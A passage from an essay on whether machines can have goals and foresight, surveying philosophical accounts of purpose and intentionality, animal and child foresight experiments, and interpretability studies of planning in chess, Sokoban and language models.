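Taylor accepted their complaint that he had not said what he thought purpose was. In his view, behaviour is purposeful if the agent wants something still in the future and acts in a way it believes will bring that about. This explains the search for the keys, because the woman wants them and believes they are in the flat. Her belief can be about keys in the flat even if there are none.

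The beliefs and desires need not be conscious. Taylor's example was a man whose chair collapses under him. In a broad sense he believed that it would hold him, though he had not thought about it at all. Counting such beliefs makes the account more realistic about people, but also a less clear reason to exclude machines. If an unconsidered expectation can be a belief, anyone who excludes machines has to explain why the torpedo's reading of the ship's position cannot be one too. Desire may be a better place to look for a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with a desire as tending to act, feel and think in certain ways. A woman who wants tea will usually make some, and will feel the urge for it if she has to wait, whereas a torpedo only steers.

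### Why a thing is there

In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), the philosopher Larry Wright tried to avoid both problems without requiring beliefs and desires. He proposed that behaviour B is for the sake of goal G if:

- B tends to bring about G
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G

If somebody lays a branch across a stream because it would make a bridge, the branch is there to help walkers cross. An identical branch that fell there may also be useful to them, but it isn't there for that purpose. The woman with the lost keys also fits the definition. Her search will fail, but she is searching because searching tends to find lost keys.

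Wright gave a similar definition of function. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is their function.

A goal and a function can differ. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light show that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant, which Wright called the goal of the movement. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says that avoiding predators is a likelier benefit, but agrees that a goal and a function can differ in this way. The goal and function of the search for gravitational wave detectors also differed when it tested too few frequencies, because it could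 reach a low loss without finding the good detector that Krenn and colleagues wanted.

Most of the bends in the ST5 antenna are there because shapes that had them did well in the simulator and so had descendants. The needless turns in its list of commands are probably not there because of any effect they had. The program made random changes without regard to whether they would help, but it kept the candidates with better (lower) scores because the engineers knew that keeping them tends to produce good antennas. So the run has a purpose on Wright's account, partly because people chose the method.

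Wright's definitions have counterexamples. Nothing tends to bring about a perpetual motion machine, because such machines are impossible, yet inventors have spent years trying to build one. Their purpose is hard to explain without mentioning what they believed. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose and goes to repair it, but passes out from the gas. The leak continues because it knocks him out, and his passing out results from the leak. By Wright's definition, the leak's function is to knock him out, which seems absurd.

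### A stored description of what is wanted

One could also look for the goal inside the machine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, does this in *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He describes a program called Builder that stacks blocks into a tower. Builder seems to want a tower because it starts again if someone knocks the tower down, but it only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks. Minsky says that to have a goal, Builder would need both this persistence and something like an image or description of a tower.

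He calls a system a difference-engine if it contains a description of the wanted state and a mechanism that keeps acting until the actual state matches that description. A thermostat is a very simple example. Its setting represents the wanted temperature, such as 20 °C, and it switches the heating on or off according to the difference between that and the room's temperature. In the ST5 program, the scoring function described the wanted performance but not the shape, and the search kept working towards the best possible score of 1.21.

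On this account, a machine can have a goal without foresight. Thompson's search had a formula for the behaviour he wanted but made no forecasts, and a thermostat makes none either. A weather model makes forecasts but has no description of the weather anyone wants. The greenhouse program needs both a forecast and a stored minimum.

Minsky thinks it is not worth asking whether difference-engines "really" want anything. He says the distinction exists only in an observer's mind, because one can predict a rolling ball's path perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. But his own definition separates the ball from the thermostat. No part of the ball describes the bottom of the hill, whereas the thermostat has a setting that one can find and turn from 20 to 23, which makes the room warmer.

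The philosopher Ernest Nagel drew a similar distinction based on how a system behaves. As Okasha explains, Nagel required that a goal-directed system be able to reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes, and that it adjust itself internally when something disturbs it. He added another condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl simply by the laws of physics. An evolutionary search easily satisfies the first requirement, because a different seed takes it through different candidates to an antenna that meets the same specification.

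The thermostat's setting came from whoever turned the dial. *The Things We Do*, the book that contains *The Engineering of Purpose*, makes the same point with a car's cruise control. When the driver reaches 65 miles per hour and presses a button, that speed becomes the system's goal. The system then adjusts the engine on every hill, even if the driver has forgotten what speed she chose. If having a goal only means storing a description and acting on it, the goal is now in the car. Many philosophers think more is needed, because they doubt that anything in the car is about speed except in the way a road sign is.

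### Searle on borrowed meaning

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle compares three sentences. "I am thirsty" reports a state the speaker has. "My lawn is thirsty" describes the grass as if it had such a state. "The French sentence *J'ai soif* means 'I am thirsty'" is literally true, but only because French speakers use those words that way. The French sentence therefore has derived intentionality, while the speaker's thirst has original intentionality.

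Searle thinks that the states of a computer have no more original intentionality than the French sentence. He argued for this in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match one shape with another and pass out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of them. He might even pass out a request for an antenna without wanting one or knowing that he had asked for it. A computer running a program also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

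The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle's critics think he underestimates how different such a system would be from a man with a few rules in his head.

Searle's argument can be applied to the ST5 searches. The second search described each arm by the 12 coordinates of its points, but the same numbers could describe the path of a garden hose. The engineers interpreted them as the shape of a wire. The simulator computed how that shape would radiate, but Searle would say that its output was also just numbers, which people interpreted as describing radio waves. On his view, the scoring function records the engineers' goal, as a shopping list records a shopper's.

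Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine. He says that brains produce original intentionality through their biological causal powers, and that an artificial thing with the same powers would have it too. He doesn't say which powers these are, so it is hard to tell from his view whether a new kind of machine has original intentionality. His view does imply that the machine's program can't be what gives it a mind.

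### Dennett's vending machine and robot

Dennett answers Searle in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, a 1987 essay. He begins with an American vending machine that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. If someone inserts a worthless metal disc of the same size and the machine goes into Q, it has made a mistake. The owners then move the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, also puts it into Q. If they keep it there because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting one is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. The machine's parts have not changed, so what Q is about depends on how people use the machine.

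Most people would agree about the vending machine but think their own thoughts are different, and Dennett's other example is meant to change their minds. A woman wants to live in the twenty-fifth century, so she arranges to hibernate in a capsule until then. She can't predict what will threaten the capsule over 400 years, so she builds a robot to carry it around, find energy and avoid danger. The robot has to plan for things she never thought of. But she built it to keep her alive, so on Searle's view all its goals are really hers.

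Dennett then points out that our genes stand in much the same relation to us as the builder does to the robot. Following Richard Dawkins, he describes organisms as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's goals are merely derived because they come from its builder's interests, then ours are derived too, because they come from natural selection. He concludes that human intentionality is derived but no less real.

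One can object that the two cases differ because the sleeper wants to survive and genes don't want anything. Natural selection also doesn't use or interpret us. The French sentence gets its meaning from people who already mean things, and nothing behind evolution could give us meaning in that way. Dennett's argument therefore does not show that human goals are derived in Searle's sense.

But the objection creates a problem for Searle's supporters. If natural selection has no intentionality, then intentionality can arise from a process that has none. A thing's origin therefore doesn't settle whether its goals are its own, and Searle's supporters need to explain why the robot could not develop its own goals in 400 years of making plans. Searle would answer that the robot has the wrong causal powers, so the dispute returns to what those powers are.

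### Content from selection and learning

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tried to explain how something can come to be about something else without anybody interpreting it. Millikan's theory, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), relies on natural selection. A honeybee that has found nectar dances, and other bees fly in a direction that depends on the dance's angle. In the past, these flights fed the hive when they led to nectar, which helps explain why bees still dance and respond to dances. According to Millikan, the dance is therefore about where the nectar is. If a cow has just eaten the flowers, the dance is false. Dark clouds can't be false about rain in this way because no process of selection preserved them for guiding anybody.

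In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that an inner state becomes a representation when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. For instance, a rat learns to press a lever when a tone sounds, since food follows. Its brain already responded to the tone, and training connected that response to the movement of its paw. The response now has the function of indicating the tone, and what it indicates helps explain why the rat presses the lever.

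A thermostat is similar to the rat except for its history. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, and the strip controls the heating because it indicates the temperature. Dretske holds that the strip's job comes from us because a person connected it to the heating, whereas the rat's own experience made the connection in its brain.

Both theories give great weight to a thing's past. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and talks to his friends. On Millikan's theory, it has no beliefs or goals at first, because its states have no history of selection or learning. She accepts this, but many philosophers think it counts against her theory. If the copy hears a forecast of rain and picks up an umbrella, it seems to do so for the same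 reason anyone else would.

Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* offers a way to reconcile historical theories with accounts like Taylor's. He argues that people do some things without being aware of reasons for them and other things because they are aware of reasons, and that these two kinds of action need different explanations. If he is right, Millikan and Taylor may each describe part of what people do.

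Training a neural network closely resembles what happened to the rat. Training adjusted the internal connections of the engineer's one-pass network over 100,000 examples. If one of the network's internal numbers happened to vary with the length of wire needed, and training strengthened its influence because this reduced the error, then that number came to control the output because of what it indicated. The engineer chose how to measure error, but the experimenter also chose when to feed the rat.

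Evolving a circuit fits Millikan's theory better than Dretske's. Thompson's program copied strings of bits because the circuits they produced responded differently to the two tones. The final circuit is therefore the product of selection for telling the tones apart, which is a good reason to call this its function. But no individual circuit learned anything. It is also unclear whether 5 volts at the output represented the 1 kHz tone, since only the scoring equipment used the signal.

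In both cases, people decided what would count as success, but this alone can't make the content borrowed. Farmers bred sheepdogs for their own purposes and train each dog to obey commands. But when a dog runs left to stop a ewe from escaping, its perception is about the ewe, and not just because the farmer interprets it that way.

These theories are harder to apply to design programs, because an evolutionary search selects among the designs and leaves the program unchanged. The ST5 program tested and bred thousands of antenna shapes, but its instructions for doing so stayed the same throughout the run. The successful antenna acquired a function, though it represents nothing. The program's scoring function still had only the job that the programmers had given it. There is a stronger case that a network trained to output designs has content of its own, because the training changed the network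 itself. AlphaEvolve combines the two, with trained language models inside a loop that programmers wrote.

### Jonas on needs

The rat learned to press the lever because it was hungry, and the experimenter did not choose that going without food would make it hungry. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought a difference like this was decisive. In a 1953 essay on cybernetics and purpose, which he later included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he accused Wiener and his colleagues of confusing carrying out a purpose, as a torpedo does, with having one.

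Jonas's reason is that living things have to keep acting in order to exist, whereas a thermostat still exists when it is switched off. An animal dies if it stops taking in matter and replacing its own substance. It therefore has needs, and it perceives and moves because of them. The torpedo has sensors and a rudder but no need that connects them, since it loses nothing by missing its target and is destroyed if it hits.

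People sometimes knowingly die for a goal, so a goal need not serve the survival of whoever has it. Jonas can reply that such a person is still a living being to whom something matters. A robot that has to find a charger before its battery runs out is a harder case. He could say that a robot with a flat battery is not dead, because someone can recharge it a year later, but a dry seed can also lie almost inactive for years and then grow. A machine that had to keep rebuilding its own parts from materials it found would be closer still to an organism, and it is not obvious how Jonas's argument would apply to it.

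Even if he is right about purposes, machines could still have foresight. The greenhouse program has nothing to lose if the seedlings die, but its forecast of 3 °C still turns on the heater. His objection is more persuasive as a reason to doubt that the goal belongs to the program, since it is the gardener who has a reason to be upset if the heater fails.

### Which accounts separate the engineer from her program?

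The first four accounts in the table are about having a goal, and the others are about whether the goal, or the content of the states that represent it, is the thing's own.

| Account | ST5 program | Thermostat | Human engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues: correction by feedback | Has a goal, if its internal scores count as feedback | Has a goal, but makes no predictions | Has a goal |
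| Taylor: desire and belief | Has no goal unless it has desires and beliefs | Same as the program | Has a goal |
| Wright: why the behaviour occurs | Has a goal, because people run such searches to get good antennas | Has a goal, because people install thermostats to keep rooms warm | Has a goal |
| Minsky: stored description and persistence | Has a goal, in its scoring function | Has a goal, in its setting | Has a goal |
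| Searle: the brain's causal powers | The goal is the engineers' | The goal is the user's | The goal is her own |
| Dennett: all goals are derived | Derived from the engineers | Derived from makers and users | Derived from natural selection |
| Millikan: a history of selection or learning | Content comes from the programmers, since selection acted on the antennas | Content comes from the makers | Content comes from evolution and her own learning |
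| Dretske: the individual's own learning | Content comes from the programmers | Content comes from the makers | Content comes from what she has learned |
| Jonas: needs | Carries out a purpose without having one | Same as the program | Has purposes, because she has needs |

Feedback, Wright's definition and the difference-engine do not distinguish between the engineer, the program and a thermostat. Dennett sees a difference of degree, since the engineer has many more goals and can pursue them in many more ways. The remaining accounts do distinguish her from the program, but their criteria would classify other machines differently. A trained network could meet Dretske's criterion without having any needs. A machine that maintained itself might meet Jonas's, but Searle would still say that its program gave it no understanding.

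None of these grounds depends on who wrote the specification. An engineer who works to a customer's specification still has a goal on every account in the table. So an engineer's choice of what her program should aim for doesn't by itself show that the goal isn't the program's own.

A more useful difference between the engineers and the program appeared when the ST5 mission changed its orbit. The engineers had specified the antenna's performance because they wanted the satellites to communicate with the ground, and they replaced the specification when it no longer served that purpose. The program had no representation of that purpose, so it had no basis for changing its scoring function. If nobody had rewritten the function, the program would have kept searching for antennas for the old orbit.

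## Which tests show foresight in animals, people and neural networks?

An orb-weaving spider stretches a frame of silk between twigs, runs spokes from the centre to the frame, and lays a temporary spiral to steady them. It then works back towards the centre, replacing the temporary spiral with a sticky one that catches flies. Young spiders can do this without having seen a web. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that a bee's cells would put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he first builds the structure in his imagination.

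He may have been right about bees, but nobody could tell from looking at a honeycomb. A spider can space its sticky thread by feeling for the previous turn with a leg, so each step can depend on the silk already there rather than on a representation of the finished web. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé similarly explained how termites could build an arch without any of them having an arch in mind. A termite is more likely to drop a pellet of soil where others have already dropped some, so small heaps grow into pillars, and pillars that stand close together may join in an arch.

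The crooked antenna presents the same problem, because we can't tell from how well it works whether anything represented the antenna in advance. A better test is to interfere with the work or set a problem that a routine would not solve.

### The wasp at the burrow

The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described such an interference in 1879. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out again and pulls the cricket in. She seems to be checking the burrow first. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away. She dragged it back to the entrance and went inside again without it. He repeated this forty times, and she never took the cricket straight in.

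Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless repetition. But in *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the experiment's history and found that endless repetition was never the standard result. Fabre had also tested another colony, whose wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later observers also got mixed results, but retellings of the story left them out.

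The mixed results don't show that the wasps have foresight. A wasp that stops checking after three rounds may only have become less responsive to a repeated event. The forty repetitions were also weaker evidence against foresight than they seemed, because we can learn little from one rigid routine about what else an animal can do. A person may go back three times to check that she locked the front door and still be able to plan a holiday.

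### Breakfast, spoons and stones

The psychologist Endel Tulving based a stricter test on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where everyone is eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass Tulving's "spoon test", an animal has to do something now that is useful only at another time and place. A squirrel eating because it is hungry doesn't count, since a present need explains the behaviour.

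Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007) ran a similar test on western scrub-jays, birds that store food. Over six days, each bird spent alternate mornings in two rooms, one with breakfast and one without. In the evenings the birds had powdered pine nuts, which they could eat but not store. Then, one evening, the researchers gave them whole nuts and let them into both rooms. The jays stored about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the other.

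A jay might have learned to connect that room with hunger and stored food there without thinking about the next morning. So in a second experiment, both rooms provided breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other always had dog food. In the evening, the birds tended to store each food in the room that would lack it. This design removes the difference in hunger, but jays may simply tend to spread each kind of food around, without anticipating what each room will lack at breakfast.

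Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested five bonobos and five orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. With the apparatus out of reach, each ape could choose from two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones before going to a waiting room. The apes took suitable tools and brought them back more often than expected by chance, after one hour in one experiment and after 14 hours overnight in another.

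Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) ran a comparable test with five ravens that had learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. An hour after the box was removed, the researchers offered the ravens the stone among other objects, and 15 minutes later they brought the box back. The ravens used the stone to open it in 86% of cases. They also learned to exchange a token for food, and did so in 78% of cases. In other trials, the wait was up to 17 hours.

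The main objection is that the useful object had already led to food during training. Suppose an animal gives each object a value w and, whenever something of value v follows the object, corrects w by a fraction r of the difference:

new w = w + r × (v − w)

If the stone's value starts at 0, r is 0.5 and an open box is worth 8, the stone's value rises to 4, then 6, then 7. A toy that never leads to food stays at 0. When offered both, the animal takes the stone because it led to food in the past. A long delay makes no difference, because the stone already has its value when the animal picks it up.

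Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out such explanations. In one control, apes received food for bringing back the right tool but had no apparatus to use it on, and they brought it back less often. However, in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated the ape and raven studies with a learning model that stores values in roughly this way. His simulated animals reproduced the main patterns in the results. The real apes and ravens may still have been thinking ahead, but these experiments don't prove that they were.

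Suddendorf, Nielsen and von Gehlen (2011) tested children's foresight with a problem that was new to them. They showed the children a box that they could not open, took them to another room for 15 minutes, and then let them choose one object to take back. Four-year-olds chose the right object, the one that would open the box, more often than chance would predict. Three-year-olds did so only if they could choose immediately. The successful children may have chosen correctly without picturing the first room, since some people who cannot imagine their own future at all can still reason about what lies ahead.

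Another test measures whether an animal or child can prepare for two possible futures. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016) dropped an object into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so that it could fall out of either of two openings. Apes and two-year-olds usually held a hand under one opening, while most four-year-olds covered both. Covering both on the first attempt requires a child to allow for an outcome that may not happen.

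Adults can also tell us what they expect. Their reports help, but what people say about a choice may not describe what led to it. Sion makes a similar point about language models, whose output may mention another path even if they didn't simulate it when making the decision.

### A rat at a junction

Brain recordings can provide evidence of foresight that behaviour doesn't. A rat's hippocampus contains "place cells", each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. If researchers know that one cell responds at a maze's junction and another halfway down its left arm, they can estimate the rat's position from which cells are active.

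Johnson and Redish (2007) decoded position from rats' neural activity as the animals approached difficult choices in a maze. Sometimes, while a rat was still at the junction, the decoded position moved ahead along one route and then along another. An earlier observer, without such recordings, would have seen only the rat stopping and turning its head from side to side. Sion notes that this pausing is a behaviour, not a direct record of thought, and that an animal could represent the future without pausing.

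The sweeps are good evidence that a rat's brain can represent places the rat has not yet reached on its current run. Johnson and Redish recorded the cells without changing their activity, so the recordings alone don't show that the sweeps caused the rat to choose a particular route.

Neural networks are easier to study than animals or people because researchers can record every number inside a network, rerun it from exactly the same start, and change a single number to see what happens. They often begin with a probe, a small model trained to read a particular piece of information from the network's activity. They then alter that activity, either by copying part of it from a run on one problem into a run on another ("activation patching") or by adding or suppressing a pattern ("steering"). If the output changes as researchers would expect from altering that information, the network was probably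 using it.

Both steps are needed because information can be readable without having any effect. A car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left, but pushing the needle to "empty" doesn't stop the engine.

### Moves ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines the network with a search through possible games. They used the network without the search. It takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move in one pass, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network, and nobody had programmed it to look ahead.

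In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network has to choose the knight move, which seems to give away a piece. Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not, because these were less likely to be solvable by simple rules of thumb.

They first tested whether a probe could identify the third move, rook to h4 in the example, from the network's activity on the original position. It was correct in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe was correct in only 15% when used on a network with random connections, so the first probe was not simply computing the move itself.

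They then altered the network. It keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so they could change one square at a time. They made a slightly different position, for example by adding a piece, in which the original solution no longer worked as well. From the run on that position, they copied the activity for a single square into the run on the original puzzle. They measured the effect on the correct first move in log odds, where p is the probability the network gives that move:

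log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

When the researchers replaced the activity for the third move's destination in one of the middle layers, the log odds fell by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the squares they did not expect to matter, the most sensitive one in each puzzle produced an average fall of only 0.55, or from 50% to about 37%.

They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In the example, it would run from h4 to g6. The network has roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares, and they set only the one for this connection to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% down to 18%.

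This is strong evidence that a representation of a later move affected the choice of an earlier one. It comes only from difficult puzzles that the researchers selected, and it doesn't show that the network compared several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though the extent of this look-ahead depended heavily on the position.

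The network can also look ahead, find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move it would have made if its processing had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The later moves of the solution were still readable in these puzzles, and altering them still had an effect. But the final layers increasingly favoured safe play, and most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

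Failing a behavioural test doesn't prove a lack of look-ahead. A nervous chess player may see a winning sacrifice but decide to protect her king instead, and if we judged her only by the move, we would conclude that she had missed it. A program that outputs a poor design may also have represented a better one.

### Boxes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and a move that looks helpful can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

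Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence.

The researchers trained one probe that used the network's activations to predict whether the player would later step onto each square of the board, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off each square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When their predictions were drawn as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

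The routes also developed before the player followed them. They grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, sometimes several at once. In one example, the network first represented an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for its first five moves, the network got 15 extra rounds of computation, and the routes they read from it became better predictions of what the player later did.

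To find out whether the routes guided the player, they built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. The network normally took the short way. They then added the pattern for "never" to its activity for squares on the short way, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. If g is the activity for a square and w the pattern that the probe associates with a direction, then:

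new g = g + w

The researchers counted a success only if the player then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

| Layer altered | Player takes the long way: probe's pattern | Untrained pattern | Box goes the long way: probe's pattern | Untrained pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
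| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained patterns sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely, so a change of route alone would be weak evidence. The large differences are more convincing, and so is the way the readings for other squares changed to fit the new route. The alteration seems to have given the network a different plan rather than just pushing the player in one direction for a single move.

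The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one, which a process could do without assigning the routes anything like a value. Even so, this network comes closer than the chess network to what an engineer does when she tries out a layout on paper, sees that the pipes would cross, and draws another.

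### Choosing a rhyme early

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model, which produces text one token at a time, looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line of verse. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by the AI company Anthropic, where the researchers worked. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model added a line that ended with "rabbit".

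The researchers used a second, more interpretable network that approximates the model and breaks its activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended with "habit" instead. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the feature for rhymes with "it" produced a line that ended with "jaguar". The researchers also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" at different points in the text, but this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

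The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts something as planning only if an early representation of a later word affects the words leading up to it. Without that effect, the representation would not guide what the model writes, and the earlier words would fit the later one only by luck, like a joke told by a comedian who knows her punchline but ignores it until the end. *What's the plan?* (2026), which tested 23 models, calls forming the representation "forward planning" and using it to generate the words in between "backward planning".

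In the carrot example, suppressing "rabbit" did change the words in between, turning the ending "like a starving rabbit" into "a powerful habit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measured this more systematically by altering the features for a rhyme and seeing how soon the new line departed from the original. The alteration made more difference than ordinary random sampling in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

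*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe's result can be misleading unless researchers also alter the activity being probed. The study used rhyming couplets, such as one whose first line ends with "fright" and whose second might end with "night". In the largest model from each of three families, a probe could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem that called for a different rhyme. One model, Gemma-3-27B, switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts.

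The same replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, although the information was readable at the line break in these models too. Altering the activity at the last word of the first line did change their rhymes. When they need a rhyme, these models seem to go back to "fright" rather than use the information at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that this information may be there only because the line break takes in information from the word before it.

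These two models might not improvise every line, since they could have prepared something about the rhyme at the earlier word. Replacing the activity there can't show whether they did, because it also replaces each model's record of the word itself.

### Paths not taken

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, investigated whether small language models consider a path they don't choose. The models were trained to find a path between two points, and each problem had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model gave one correct path, the researchers checked whether its activity before the answer also contained information about the other correct path.

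They compressed the activity into a limited set of codes and calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

If two people write down the result of the same coin toss, you can tell from either note what is written on the other, and the mutual information between the notes is 1 bit. If they toss separate coins, it is 0.

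With the usual training method, the activity shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy on short problems. On longer problems the ratio was only 1.45, and the model found a correct path 60% of the time. On the short problems, the activity contained more information about the second stop than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest the model may partly work backwards from the destination. On an artificial grammar, where the next word depends mostly on its neighbours, information about later choices faded quickly.

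The researchers measured the model's activity without altering it, and they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. In the terms of Sion's *Before the Choice*, the results are evidence that the activity had future-directed content, but they don't show what computation produced that content or whether it guided the model's answer.

Sion's own experiments show how hard it is to establish even the content. A much larger model, Gemma-4-31B, chose between routes A and B through an invented maze described in words. Sion recorded the model's activity just before it answered, and used a probe to identify which of six candidate places came second on the route the model was about to reject. The probe scored a point only if it was right in both of two related mazes, which independent random guesses would achieve once in 36 attempts (0.028).

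Sion fixed the criterion for success in advance and ran the final test once. The probe clearly failed, scoring 0.020 over 293 pairs of mazes. A simple method that used a few features of the text and the model's choice, but nothing from inside the model, scored 0.195.

Later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even places that the description named, so its failure to detect the rejected route does not show that the model had no representation of it.

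A better probe then seemed to identify the place on the rejected route, but only because that place could be inferred from the one on the chosen route. Just two places were at the right distance, one on each route. A method that recognised the place on the chosen route and named the other scored 0.818, while the probe that looked for the rejected place directly scored 0.688.

Sion therefore designed pairs of mazes in which the rejected route forked. In one maze the first branch led to a reward and the second to a dead end, and in the other maze they were reversed. The model's choice stayed the same, and so did the activity that represented the two candidates. A method that used only the choice and this activity would give the same result for both mazes, so it would be right exactly once in each pair, an accuracy of 0.5. To do better, the probe needed information from the activity just before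 the answer.

This time the probe passed its checks. It identified a place on the chosen route from 12 candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, and found that route's continuation with an accuracy of 0.756. For the rejected route, its accuracy was 0.521. A result at least this good would occur about 18% of the time if the activity contained no usable information (p = 0.18).

The second failure is more informative than the first because the probe worked on other targets, but it doesn't show that the information was absent. Sion studied one model at one moment with one kind of probe, and treats the result as exploratory. If the true accuracy were about 0.52, a new test with 600 groups of mazes would have only about a 35% chance of detecting it. Accuracy rose to 0.703 when the rules that differed came earlier in the description, so that the candidates' own activity could differ too. This doesn't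 show that the model simulated the rejected route either, because the probe may have picked up information the model got just from processing the rules.

### Testing a design program

None of these experiments examined a program that designs devices. An ordinary evolutionary search does not need a probe, because its forecasts can be read from its code. A trained network or language model does need one, because its programmers did not write the rules it uses to produce a design.

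In the earlier antenna example, change A improves the antenna slightly, while change B spoils it at first but makes a much better one possible. Researchers could prepare two versions of this problem. A's immediate score would be the same in both versions, and so would B's. After one further change, the best score reachable from A would be 4 in both versions, while the best reachable from B would be 9 in the first and 2 in the second. A program that looks one change further ahead should choose B in the first version and A in the second.

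The ravens show why this isn't enough. If side branches had often led to good antennas in training, the program might choose B because of what it had learned about side branches. So the test problems would need components or requirements for which the training provided no ready answer. Even then, a good record could have more than one explanation, as with behavioural measures of goal-directedness in general.

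The next step would be to record the program's activity before it proposes a change, and use a probe to read from that activity the score that B would eventually make possible. The probe should do better than both a method that sees only the problem and the same probe on an untrained network. It should also be able to read something the network must represent to do the task. Otherwise, its failure to find the score would be as uninformative as Sion's first result.

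The researchers could then copy the activity that represents the 2 into the version where the true answer is 9. If the program now chose A, although the problem still favoured B, the forecast would be guiding the choice. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect. To test whether the program computes the forecast or merely retrieves it, they could give it extra rounds of computation, as Bush and colleagues did, and see whether the forecast became more accurate. A failure at any stage could also mean the researchers had looked in the wrong layer.

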